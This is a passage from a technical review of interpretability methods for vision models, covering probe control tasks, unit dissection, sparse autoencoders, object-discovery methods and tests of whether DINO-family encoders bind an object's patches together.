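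Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this danger for language. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The selectivity of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control:

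| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could memorise random labels almost as well as it could label real parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the features. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe could identify words more easily from the first layer.

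Patches of a photograph do not come from a vocabulary, so vision needs a different control. Position is a good basis for one, because the subject of a photograph tends to be in the middle. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for position when probing a language model's internal states during step-by-step reasoning. States at some positions in the chain succeeded more often than others, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

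The shuffled control is easy to apply to images. To test a probe that separates figure from ground, the tester would collect the top-left patch of every photograph, shuffle the "thing" and "surroundings" labels among those patches, and do the same at each of the other 195 positions. The shuffled labels still reflect photographers' habit of putting things in the middle, but they no longer depend on what is in each photograph. Any accuracy the real probe has above the control's must come from something other than position.

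Random labels for each position would be a worse choice here. Vision transformers add a position vector to every patch, so a probe might predict the random labels because the features encode position. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found the same weakness in the language version. One method it tested reached 74.48% accuracy on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that a representation can still contain the information needed to predict random labels.

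Researchers also disagree about how hard a control should be. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. Memorising is then the best strategy, which makes the control unlike the task it is meant to match. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring instead how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule produces a longer message, even if its final accuracy is high.

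### Matching single units to labelled regions

A probe can combine all of a network's features, so a success does not reveal whether any single feature stands for the concept. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, looked for such features in convolutional networks. They assembled a collection of images, Broden, in which people had marked the regions showing objects, parts, materials and other concepts, pixel by pixel in most cases. Each unit of a convolutional layer produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position. The procedure has four steps:

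1. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the places above that level.
3. For every concept, divide the area where the marks and the labelled region overlap by the total area that either covers.
4. Call the unit a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

A score of 0.04 is low. If the marked and labelled areas were the same size, an overlap of 8% would reach it. But the threshold can't be very strict, because the marks cover so few pixels. For a concept that fills 5% of the pixels, even marks that all fell inside the labelled region would score only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

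They also asked people whether the labels fitted. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. In a typical false positive, the procedure labelled a unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Crosswalks contain many horizontal lines, so a unit that detects this texture can be mislabelled as an object detector. Adding fences, blinds and striped shirts to the labelled images would help to expose such units.

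The method can also miss concepts. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information, and a linear probe could read all of it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Concepts evidently align with single units more than they would by chance, but a network could also encode them without that alignment.

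Bau and colleagues tested several self-supervised networks trained on early pretext tasks, and found many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, as expected, because its input contained no colour. The shortage of object detectors may mean that these networks encoded little about objects, or that they spread information about objects over many units. The drawing agents could use this information whether it was in single units or spread over many, because the sender's first learned matrix mixes all of VGG16's features.

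*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) also objects that only about a quarter of the concepts in the collection matched any unit, and that a match does not show that the network uses the unit for that concept.

### Predicting clusters from labels

Probes and unit matching both test one concept at a time. A representation may instead encode a combination, such as "red square", without encoding "red" separately. *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* (Laina, Asano and Vedaldi, 2022) illustrates this with four tight clusters of points: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. If the two red clusters lie at opposite corners, no straight line separates red from blue, and a linear probe for colour does no better than guessing, even though each cluster is easy to name by its colour and shape.

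Their solution is to run the prediction backwards. They first divide the features of a large set of photographs into *K* = 1,000 clusters, using only the distances between feature vectors. They then describe each photograph by a long list of attributes and train a linear model to predict the cluster from the attributes. The attributes include ImageNet's labels and the outputs of classifiers for objects, scenes, materials and textures. The score is based on the mutual information between clusters and attributes:

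$$I=H(\text{cluster})-H(\text{cluster}\mid\text{attributes})$$

*H* is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a cluster. With ten equally common clusters, the entropy is 3.3 bits. If the attributes narrow each photograph down to two equally likely clusters, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the attributes have supplied 2.3 bits. The linear model can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty on average, so the procedure tends to underestimate how much information clusters and attributes share. Laina and colleagues rescale the result, and the figures below use a scale up to 100.

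A vision transformer trained with DINO scored 81.5, and one trained on ImageNet's labels scored 94.4. The supervised network had an advantage because those labels were among the attributes. Still, DINO's clusters matched human descriptions closely without training on labels. The ranking also differed from that of ordinary linear probes. Among older convolutional networks, DINO did slightly better than MoCo-v3, another self-supervised method, on a linear probe for ImageNet's classes (75.3% versus 74.6%), but its clusters were harder to describe (68.7 versus 71.5).

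An object's name was not enough to describe some clusters. Laina and colleagues found two that fitted the label "French horn", and could explain the difference only after adding attributes for people. One cluster presumably showed the instrument being played. For MoCo-v1, an early method, adding materials or scenes to ImageNet's labels raised the score by 2.9 points each, slightly more than adding further object labels (2.7). For MoCo-v3, the same additions raised it by only 0.2, 0.3 and 1.5 points. MoCo-v3 was the better network, and its clusters were closer to ImageNet's own classes.

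Context also causes the method's false positives. As with boats and water, a cluster of photographs that share only grass could be mistaken for a concept of cows. Automatic attribute labels add another risk, because a classifier that relies on grass to label cows would make the same mistakes as the network under test. The score also rises with the number of clusters, *K*, so scores are comparable only at the same *K*.

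For the drawing agents, the same approach would avoid the problem of wrongly named scribbles. A tester could cluster the sketches and measure how well the true classes predict the clusters, without anyone having to recognise what the sketches show.

### Finding concepts with sparse autoencoders

All of these methods can find only concepts that someone thought to label. A sparse autoencoder searches the features themselves for recurring patterns. It rebuilds each feature vector *x* from a large dictionary of directions $d_j$:

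$$x\approx b+\sum_{j} z_j\,d_j,\qquad z_j\ge 0,\ \text{with only a few } z_j \text{ above zero}$$

Here *b* is a learned constant vector. Each $z_j$, called a latent, gives the strength of one pattern. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the error in rebuilding *x*. Researchers then look at the images or patches where a latent is most active and try to name what these inputs have in common.

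Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They rebuilt each patch's 768 features from a dictionary of 32,000 directions, with about eight active at a time. The reconstruction captured more than 88% of the variation in the features across 1.4 million photographs. They then trained linear probes for several tasks and calculated how much each direction contributed.

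The 50 latents most important for finding the outlines of things all responded along contours or boundaries. Some of the latents most important for recognising rabbits, foxes or cats were active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. Masking the animal made them disappear, so they depend on the animal even though they look like background detectors. A map of where a latent is active therefore doesn't necessarily show where its concept is in the image.

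Both findings suggest that DINOv2's features contain information about figure and ground, which it acquired without labels. But the probes that selected the latents used labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether DINOv2 itself relies on those latents.

Many latents have nothing to do with objects. Fel and colleagues found some for lighting and motion blur, and three that were active in every image and marked its left, right or bottom. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared several networks and found that the concepts unique to DINOv2 included perspective lines and depth. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) analyzed DINOv3 with a variant that groups latents into blocks. When the researchers moved a simulated sun around 3D models, one concept followed the light in the same way on a bunny, a cow and a teapot. So a pattern can cover a connected region of an image without representing an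 object.

Naming latents after looking at a few images easily produces false positives, because people are good at finding a common theme and, with tens of thousands of latents, some will fit a theme by luck. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders could get similar interpretability scores on language models with random weights and on trained ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of the autoencoder at random values and still obtained an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for full training. They also generated artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, while accounting for 71% of the variation in the data. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct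 the data well without containing the right concepts.

The results for vision are somewhat more encouraging than those from the experiments on language models and artificial data. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored latents on how well they covered broad categories that include several narrower ones. On DINOv2, 479 latents scored above 0.99, compared with 6 random directions and none of the original features, but those 479 were only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 latents.

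### Removing the object

Even a latent that matches a label well may respond to something that often appears with the object. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a latent that matched the label "sports ball". The four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball, so the latent was apparently responding to tennis.

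To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to erase one kind of object from everyday scenes while keeping the rest. The final set had 2,534 pairs of images, all checked by people, covering 79 kinds of objects. For each kind, the researchers found up to three latents that together best matched the label on ordinary photographs. They then counted how often these latents switched off when the object was erased, and subtracted the cases where they switched on. For an untrained autoencoder the result was close to zero, as it should be. By contrast, a common score for whether a latent responds to similar images barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

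The removal test sometimes contradicted the labels. With CLIP's features, larger dictionaries generally matched the labels better, but beyond a certain size most designs responded less reliably when the object disappeared. The effect was milder with DINOv2. Klotz and colleagues also found that latents for objects still in the picture changed in about 12% of cases. Unintended edits by the image generator probably caused some of these changes, so a tester should subtract a similar baseline.

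The same pairs could improve the test of the drawing agents. After training on everyday scenes, the sender would draw both versions of each photograph, with and without the dog, and an independent grader would name both sketches. If the grader still answers "dog" when the dog is gone, the sketch conveys the surroundings, such as a park or sofa. If erasing the dog changes the answer but erasing a bench of the same size does not, the sketch conveys the animal.

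## Testing whether the parts of an object are bound together

If erasing the dog from a photograph makes the sketch stop looking like a dog, the sketch conveys the animal, but the encoder may not represent the dog's head and tail as parts of one object. Nearly all the evidence on this question comes from vision transformers, especially DINO and its successors DINOv2 and DINOv3. Several methods group patches using the network's attention or the similarities between patches, without training a probe. They need labels only for scoring, but most of them test whether the network separates figure from ground, not whether it binds an object's parts together.

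### Attention maps

Researchers call each of the parallel attention computations in a layer a head. Within one head of the last layer, the class token's query $q_{\text{CLS}}$ and the key $k_i$ of patch *i* give a score, which the survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) writes as

$$\alpha_i=q_{\text{CLS}}\cdot k_i .$$

These scores form an attention map when laid out on the patch grid. Caron and colleagues turned such maps into outlines by keeping the patches with the most attention until they held 60% of the total. They compared these with outlines drawn by people in PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs of 20 kinds of objects. They measured overlap as the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover together. For the best head of each network, the overlap was 45.9% for a small vision transformer trained with DINO, 27.3% for the same design trained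 on labels and 22.0% for random weights.

The random network did about as well as chance. A map with equal attention everywhere would keep 60% of the patches. If the object fills a quarter of the picture, the kept patches and the object share 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 of the picture and together cover 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.70, so the score is 0.15 / 0.70, or about 21%. DINO's maps score much higher, although its training never used object outlines.

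An earlier layer can score higher than the last. *Spec²R* (Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap at all twelve layers of a larger model. DINO's maps scored 31.0% at the last layer and 39.2% at the sixth. DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on labels, scored 17.0% at the last layer and 43.8% at the eighth. A tester who checked only the last layer would wrongly conclude that this network contained little information about figure and ground. *Teaching Matters* (2022) likewise found that networks trained on labels or captions fall behind mainly in their later layers. Picking the best head and layer requires human outlines, so the tester should pick them on one set of images and report the score on another.

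### Cutting a graph of similar patches

An attention map uses only the class token's relation to each patch. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, use the relations among all the patches. Their method, TokenCut, has four steps:

1. Take the last-layer key of every patch and compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
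2. Link patches *i* and *j* with strength $E_{ij}=1$ if their similarity is at least 0.2, and with strength 0.00001 otherwise.
3. Divide the patches into two sets, *A* and *B*, with weak links between them.
4. Choose one set as the foreground and keep its largest connected region.

The third step looks for the division with the lowest cost

$$\text{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)}+\frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)},$$

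where $C(A,B)$ is the total strength of the links from *A* to *B*, and *V* is the set of all patches. The denominators prevent the method from simply cutting off one isolated patch. To find a good division quickly, TokenCut solves $(D-E)y=\mu Dy$, where *D* is a diagonal matrix holding each patch's total link strength. The solution with the second smallest $\mu$ assigns a number to every patch, and the method splits the patches at the average. It takes the side with the largest absolute value as the foreground, on the assumption that an object has fewer strong links to the picture as a whole than the background does.

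With DINO's features, the box around the resulting region matched an object in 68.8% of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 45.8% for boxes based on DINO's attention maps. A box counts as a match if it overlaps any true box by more than half.

TokenCut groups two identical cars together because their patches are similar. Suppose a picture of 196 patches has 40 patches on each car and 116 on the road. Any two car patches are similar, and so are any two road patches, but car patches are not similar to road patches. Separating both cars from the road cuts only the tiny links between dissimilar patches and scores about 0.00002. Separating one car from everything else cuts 40 × 40 = 1,600 full links between the cars and scores 1,600/3,200 + 1,600/16,656 ≈ 0.60. TokenCut chooses the split with the lower score. If there is road between the cars, the last step discards one of them. If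 one car partly hides the other, the final box surrounds both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a single salient object, misses one of two overlapping objects and cannot handle occlusion.

### Affinity maps

An affinity map gives the cosine similarity between the features of one chosen patch, the seed, and those of every other patch. This is closer to a test of binding, because the map can change with the seed. In an image of two cars, a map seeded on the left car should show low similarity to the right car.

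Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, score these maps with a standard tool, the ROC curve. For a threshold $\theta$, they compute two rates:

$$\text{TPR}(\theta)=\frac{\text{patches inside the object with similarity above }\theta}{\text{all patches inside the object}}$$

$$\text{FPR}(\theta)=\frac{\text{patches outside the object with similarity above }\theta}{\text{all patches outside the object}}$$

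The first is the true positive rate and the second is the false positive rate. Lowering $\theta$ raises both rates from 0 to 1, tracing a curve, and the score is the area under that curve. For a single map, this area is the probability that a random patch inside the object is more similar to the seed than a random patch outside it. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adeli and colleagues averaged the curves over 255 everyday scenes from COCO, with the seed on an object at the centre of each image. In DINOv3, deeper layers generally scored higher. Models with higher scores tended to better predict people's reaction times in a grouping task.

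This score can be high just because patches of the same object tend to be close together. If the seed is at the centre of a round object, a map that fades with distance from the seed ranks every patch inside the object above every patch outside it, so it scores a perfect 1 without using the image. A tester should report the score of such a distance-only map, or compare inside and outside patches that are equally far from the seed.

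Cosine similarity has another weakness in newer encoders. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) fed networks white noise. Every pixel in white noise is independent of the others, so any pattern that extends over neighbouring patches must come from the network. In the Base model of DINOv2, some directions in the features formed regular patterns across the grid of patches. These directions were 8% of the total but accounted for 53% of the variation between patches in ordinary photographs. They can therefore largely determine which patches have high cosine similarity, whatever objects are present.

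When Lin and colleagues scaled these directions down, TokenCut's score with this model rose from 47.7% to 65.4% on VOC 2007, without any training. The features already contained the information about objects, so a low score from a method based on cosine similarity is weak evidence that the information is missing. White noise is a simple control for the opposite error, because any "object" that a method finds in noise must be false.

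### Information spread over layers and heads

TokenCut uses only the last layer's keys. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that this discards useful information. Their method, Object-DINO, computes three similarity maps for every head in every layer, from the queries, keys and values. With $\hat r_i$ as patch *i*'s query, key or value scaled to length one, each map is

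$$A^{(r)}_{ij}=\frac{\exp(\hat r_i\cdot\hat r_j/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(\hat r_i\cdot\hat r_m/\tau)},\qquad \tau=60 .$$

The method averages the three maps for each head and sorts the heads into five groups by how similar their maps are. It then keeps the group with the most heads from the last layer and gives the combined similarities of all the heads in that group to TokenCut.

With DINOv3, this raised the score on VOC 2007 from 26.0% to 30.8%. Using only the selected heads in the last layer gave 27.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from earlier layers. With DINOv2, the score rose from 16.2% to 25.7%. Lin and colleagues obtained much higher scores for unmodified TokenCut with DINOv2 on the same dataset, between 40.7% and 47.7% depending on model size. Differences in image resolution or implementation may be responsible, so only comparisons within one paper are informative.

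The rule for choosing heads assumes that the last layer is a good guide to which heads respond to objects. The selected heads resemble a large share of that layer by construction, so the better scores, which come from a separate measurement, are stronger evidence that information about objects is spread out. Researchers also disagree about the last layer. Rawlekar and colleagues found that 4 of its 12 heads in DINOv3 were poor at picking out objects, whereas Adeli and colleagues found that all 12 had similar affinity-map scores. The two groups used different measures, one comparing patterns over the whole image and the other measuring similarity to a seed on the central object.

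Rawlekar and colleagues state that their method separates only foreground from background. The same is true of any method that outputs a single salient region. Using that region to test binding assumes that any two patches in it belong to the same object. If the region contains *k* objects of equal size, the assumption holds for only about 1/*k* of the pairs, so with three equally sized cars it is wrong for about two thirds of them. The usual score would not reveal this problem, because it does not evaluate pairs and because the assumption is correct in a photograph with one object.

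### Asking whether two patches share an object

Li, Kording and colleagues trained probes to predict whether two patches, with feature vectors *x* and *y*, lie on the same object. They used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. DINOv2 divided each picture into a grid of 37 by 37 patches, or 1,369 in total. In each pass through the data, they sampled 64 patches per picture and trained the probes on the pairs among them.

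They compared several probes. In the formulas below, $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability, and the constant *b* and the other weights are learned.

| Probe | Probability that the patches share an object | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\sigma(w\cdot x+w\cdot y+b)$ | Properties of each patch on its own |
| Diagonal quadratic | $\sigma\left(\sum_k w_k x_k y_k+b\right)$ | Agreement between the patches in single features |
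| Full quadratic | $\sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b)$ | Agreement in combinations of features |
| Pointwise | $\sum_c p_c(x)\,p_c(y)$ | A label for each patch, compared afterwards |

In the quadratic probe, $W_1$ and $W_2$ differ only in the signs of some rows, so swapping the two patches does not change the answer. In the pointwise probe, $p_c(x)$ is the probability that patch *x* has label *c*. Li and colleagues trained one version of this probe to predict the patch's object class and another to predict which individual object in the picture the patch belonged to.

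The quadratic probe clearly outperformed the linear one, and Li and colleagues conclude that the network encodes binding in quadratic form. But a linear probe could never have captured sameness, whatever the features contained. Call its score before the conversion to a probability $s(x,y)$. Then

$$s(x,y)=\tfrac12\bigl[s(x,x)+s(y,y)\bigr].$$

Suppose *x* lies on a dog and *y* on a car. A correct probe should give a positive score to two nearly identical patches on the dog, and to two on the car. The linear probe's formula then forces it to also give a positive score to the pair *x* and *y*. Its accuracy therefore measures how well single-patch properties can predict whether two patches belong to the same object, for example by answering "same" when both look like part of a large surface. The quadratic probe's advantage shows only that it uses more than single-patch properties.

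The full quadratic probe beat the diagonal one, so the information about which patches belong to the same object is spread over combinations of features rather than held in separate dimensions. It also beat the pointwise probe for classes, which treats any two cars as one object, so class alone does not explain its accuracy. Its advantage over the pointwise probe for individual objects is harder to interpret. That probe was trained with a different loss to assign patches to numbered objects, and it might have done worse because this task was harder to learn.

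The quadratic probe reached 90.2% at layer 18 of the 24 layers in DINOv2's Large model. Most pairs in the test lie on different objects, so always answering "different" gives 72.6%. The share of this baseline's errors that the probe removes is

$$\frac{(1-0.726)-(1-0.902)}{1-0.726}=\frac{0.176}{0.274}\approx 64\%.$$

That is a large improvement, but the overall accuracy doesn't show how well the probe does on pairs that share an object. The probe could reach 90.2% by getting every different-object pair right but only 64% of same-object pairs, or by getting every same-object pair right and 13% of different-object pairs wrong. A tester should therefore report the two accuracies separately.

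Li and colleagues also tried simpler rules. A single threshold on the distance between two patches' feature vectors gave 77.2%. The quadratic probe also beat rules based on cosine similarity and on the network's attention. However, the printed formula for the cosine rule makes similar patches less likely to count as one object, which would make the rule useless. This may be a misprint. A fair cosine baseline should learn its threshold from the data and classify two patches as the same object when their similarity is above it.

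### Identical cars

To find the limits of the probe, Li and colleagues made a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In early layers, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In middle layers, it mostly grouped patches on the same object. In later layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together. In a simpler picture with two identical cars and a boat, the probe gave many pairs of patches from different cars a score close to 1 by the last layer.

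The network can tell the identical cars apart only by their position. If patches *i* and *j* had the same pixels and the same position vector, their queries would be equal, so they would give the same weights to all other patches and receive the same result. Li and colleagues also trained a probe to predict a patch's coordinates, and its errors increased markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network discards position in its later layers, which would explain why the identical cars merge there.

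Binding is hard to distinguish from location. Li and colleagues subtracted the features of one car from those of three identical copies, patch by patch, and the differences formed three separate clusters. They interpret the clusters as representations of individual objects. But each copy was also displaced from the first car by a fixed amount, so a code for position alone could produce the same clusters. A useful control would replace the cars with one long, evenly painted wall. If the probe separated the left and right ends of the wall as clearly as it separated the cars, it would be measuring position.

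### Removing the binding signal

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues changed it at layer 18. They used the trained quadratic probe to divide each patch's features into a binding part and a remainder. In one experiment, they shuffled the binding parts among patches of the same image. In the other, they moved each patch's binding part towards the average for its object, which they computed using outlines drawn by people.

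They then retrained linear classifiers to outline either kinds of things or individual objects, and measured the average overlap with the true outlines. They also measured DINO's training loss, where lower is better.

| Change to the binding part | Outlining kinds | Outlining individuals | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Shuffled at a ratio of one half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
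| Fully shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | not measured |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | not measured |

Full shuffling reduced the score for individual objects by a fifth and the score for kinds of object by a ninth. One would expect this difference if the shuffled part mainly held information about which patches belong to the same individual object.

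The experiment is weaker evidence that the network itself relies on binding. The outlining scores come from classifiers that Li and colleagues added, so the scores show that the information is useful to someone reading the features. The DINO loss, which rose by 9%, better measures whether the network itself uses the information. But Li and colleagues report no control that shuffles an equally large, unrelated part of the features. They also left out some components of DINOv2's loss, including the patch-level task.

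The averages that replace the binding parts come from human outlines, which raises a different problem. The features already contain part of the answer before the classifier is applied, so an improvement of two points on individual objects is unsurprising.

The evidence from attention is also modest. In two middle layers, the probe's scores correlated with the next layer's attention weights at 0.16 and 0.20, which accounts for only 3% to 4% of the variation in those weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

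### Binding weakens with distance

Two random patches on the same object are usually close together, so a probe can reach high accuracy by linking neighbours. Singal tested how much the answer depends on distance. The study used equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs for training, then measured the probability that the probe assigned to "same" for pairs that really did share an object. This probability fell with the distance *d* between the patches, counted in patches:

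$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how quickly binding weakens, and *c* is the level at which it stops falling. For an early layer of DINOv3 on COCO, the fit gave $\lambda\approx5.5$ patches and $c\approx0.43$. Singal gives no value for *a*, but the nearest pairs had an average probability of 0.69. If they were about 1.5 patches apart, then *a* is about 0.34. For a near pair, 2 patches apart, the formula gives

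$$0.34\,e^{-2/5.5}+0.43\approx0.24+0.43=0.67 .$$

For a pair 15 patches apart, it gives

$$0.34\,e^{-15/5.5}+0.43\approx0.02+0.43=0.45 .$$

The second value agrees with the measured 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

Large objects contain more distant pairs, so Singal also measured the fall separately for objects of different sizes. On ADE20K, with the same layer of DINOv3, the smallest and largest size groups gave these probabilities:

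| Distance in patches | Objects of size 8–16 | Objects of size 64 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. Most of that fall is probably an effect of distance, because size made little difference at any given distance.

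Singal points out that we should expect some weakening with distance, because nearby patches tend to have similar features. The more interesting claim is that binding levels off at *c* instead of vanishing. However, the floor of 0.43 means little until it is compared with the probe's output for equally distant patches on different objects. If that were also 0.43, the probe would not be detecting binding at that distance.

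One experiment suggests that the features encode more than proximity. For each of their 255 scenes, Adeli and colleagues placed pairs of dots on the same object and on two different objects, at matched distances. They trained a two-layer network to tell the two cases apart from features of DINOv2's Base model, using about 30,000 similar pairs from other images. It classified 89.0% of the 1,020 test pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the distances were matched, the network could not have relied on proximity. It could still have used class, since a rider and a horse, for example, are different kinds of object as well as separate objects.

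### Objects of the same class

Singal tested for the influence of class by looking at patches on different objects. The probe wrongly answered "same" 13.5 points more often in DINOv2, and 12.5 points more often in DINOv3, when the two objects belonged to the same class. To check that this was not an effect of distance, the study sorted the pairs into distance bins and compared only pairs in the same bin:

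$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\left(A_k^{\text{different class}}-A_k^{\text{same class}}\right)$$

Here $A_k$ is the probe's accuracy in bin *k*, and the weights $w_k$ sum to one. The gap was 12.6 points after matching on distance and 13.1 after matching on object size. A classifier that only applied a fitted threshold to cosine similarity had a gap of 4.8 points for DINOv2 and 6.0 for DINOv3. Class therefore reduced the trained probe's accuracy more than it reduced the similarity classifier's.

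On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects that covered fewer than 24 patches. The probe otherwise seems most reliable on small objects, so a good overall score can hide serious confusion between two cups on a table. This is consistent with the red cars merging in later layers. DINOv2's features contain information about individual objects, since the quadratic probe beat the class probe, but that information is mixed with information about kinds of objects.

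Singal found that the probe grouped a part with its whole, such as a handle with its mug, as often as it grouped two patches within the whole. The probe therefore suits a test that counts the mug as one object, but a tester who wanted to find parts would need a different one.

Occluded objects initially seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones. After matching on size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2, so Singal concludes that occlusion has no effect. The explanation is that occluded objects in ADE20K tend to be larger and more central, which is puzzling because larger objects did worse in the test of size and should have lowered the occluded group's score. A tester repeating the analysis should report the effect for every size group, not only the average. The result also doesn't establish that the probe can join the two visible halves of a dog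 behind a tree, because many occluded objects are still visible as one piece. Li and colleagues show a picture in which their probe correctly joins separated regions of one deer, but one example doesn't establish that it does so reliably.

### From pairs to whole objects

Answers about binding also have to be consistent across pairs, and a probe that weakens with distance can give inconsistent ones. Suppose patches on a car's wheel, door and bonnet lie in a row, each 6 patches from the next. The COCO formula gives 0.54 for each neighbouring pair and 0.47 for the wheel and the bonnet, which are 12 patches apart. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe would classify both neighbouring pairs as the same object but the wheel and the bonnet as different objects. These figures are averages, and individual cars will vary, but they show that good answers about pairs do not necessarily group patches into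 whole objects.

One repair is to trust the probe only on nearby pairs of patches and join the linked pairs in chains, much as Spelke's cohesion principle joins points through a connected path. But a single wrong link can merge two touching objects. If 30 pairs of patches straddle the boundary between two cars, and the probe has an independent 5% chance of wrongly linking each pair, the chance of at least one wrong link is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. A test of whether a representation contains whole objects should therefore score the final groups as well as the pairs.

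### A checklist for a binding test

These checks also work for convolutional networks if the tester treats each position in the feature grid as a patch, as Adeli and colleagues did. The drawing agents' VGG16 produces only a 6-by-6 grid, so testing it over longer distances would require larger input images.

- Balance the pairs. Use as many same-object as different-object pairs, so that guessing gives 50%, and report the accuracy for each kind.
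- Match on distance and size. Compare pairs only within the same bins, and include enough distant pairs to measure accuracy there. Resample whole images to estimate the uncertainty, because pairs from one image are not independent.
- Include a cosine baseline. Fit its threshold on separate images, and for newer encoders repeat it after scaling down the directions that dominate on white noise.
- Try several families of probe. In DINOv3, the fall in binding probability from near to far pairs was 0.19, 0.33 or 0.44 depending on the probe. All three probes support the claim that binding weakens, but none of them settles by how much.
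- Test same-class pairs separately. Include identical objects side by side, and use the evenly painted wall to check whether the probe is responding to position.

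## Comparing training objectives

Most of the evidence for binding comes from DINOv2 and DINOv3, but a good score for one network doesn't show that its training objective is responsible, because networks also differ in size, architecture and training images. Isolating the effect of the objective requires comparing networks that differ in as little else as possible.

### The published scores

Three studies tested whether several kinds of network can tell if two patches lie on the same object. Li, Kording and colleagues used random pairs of patches from ADE20K, and Adeli and colleagues used their dot pairs at matched distances. Singal used COCO, with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs for training. Singal's scores are areas under the ROC curve. A dash marks a missing score.

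| Vision transformer | Li and colleagues (baseline 72.6%) | Adeli and colleagues (baseline 50%) | Singal (chance 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | – | 91.9% | – |
| DINOv2 | 90.2% | 89.0% | – |
| First DINO | – | 76.5% | – |
| MAE | 76.3% | 80.7% | 0.54 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | – | 0.85 |
| Trained on labels | 84.2% | 70.6–72.2% | – |

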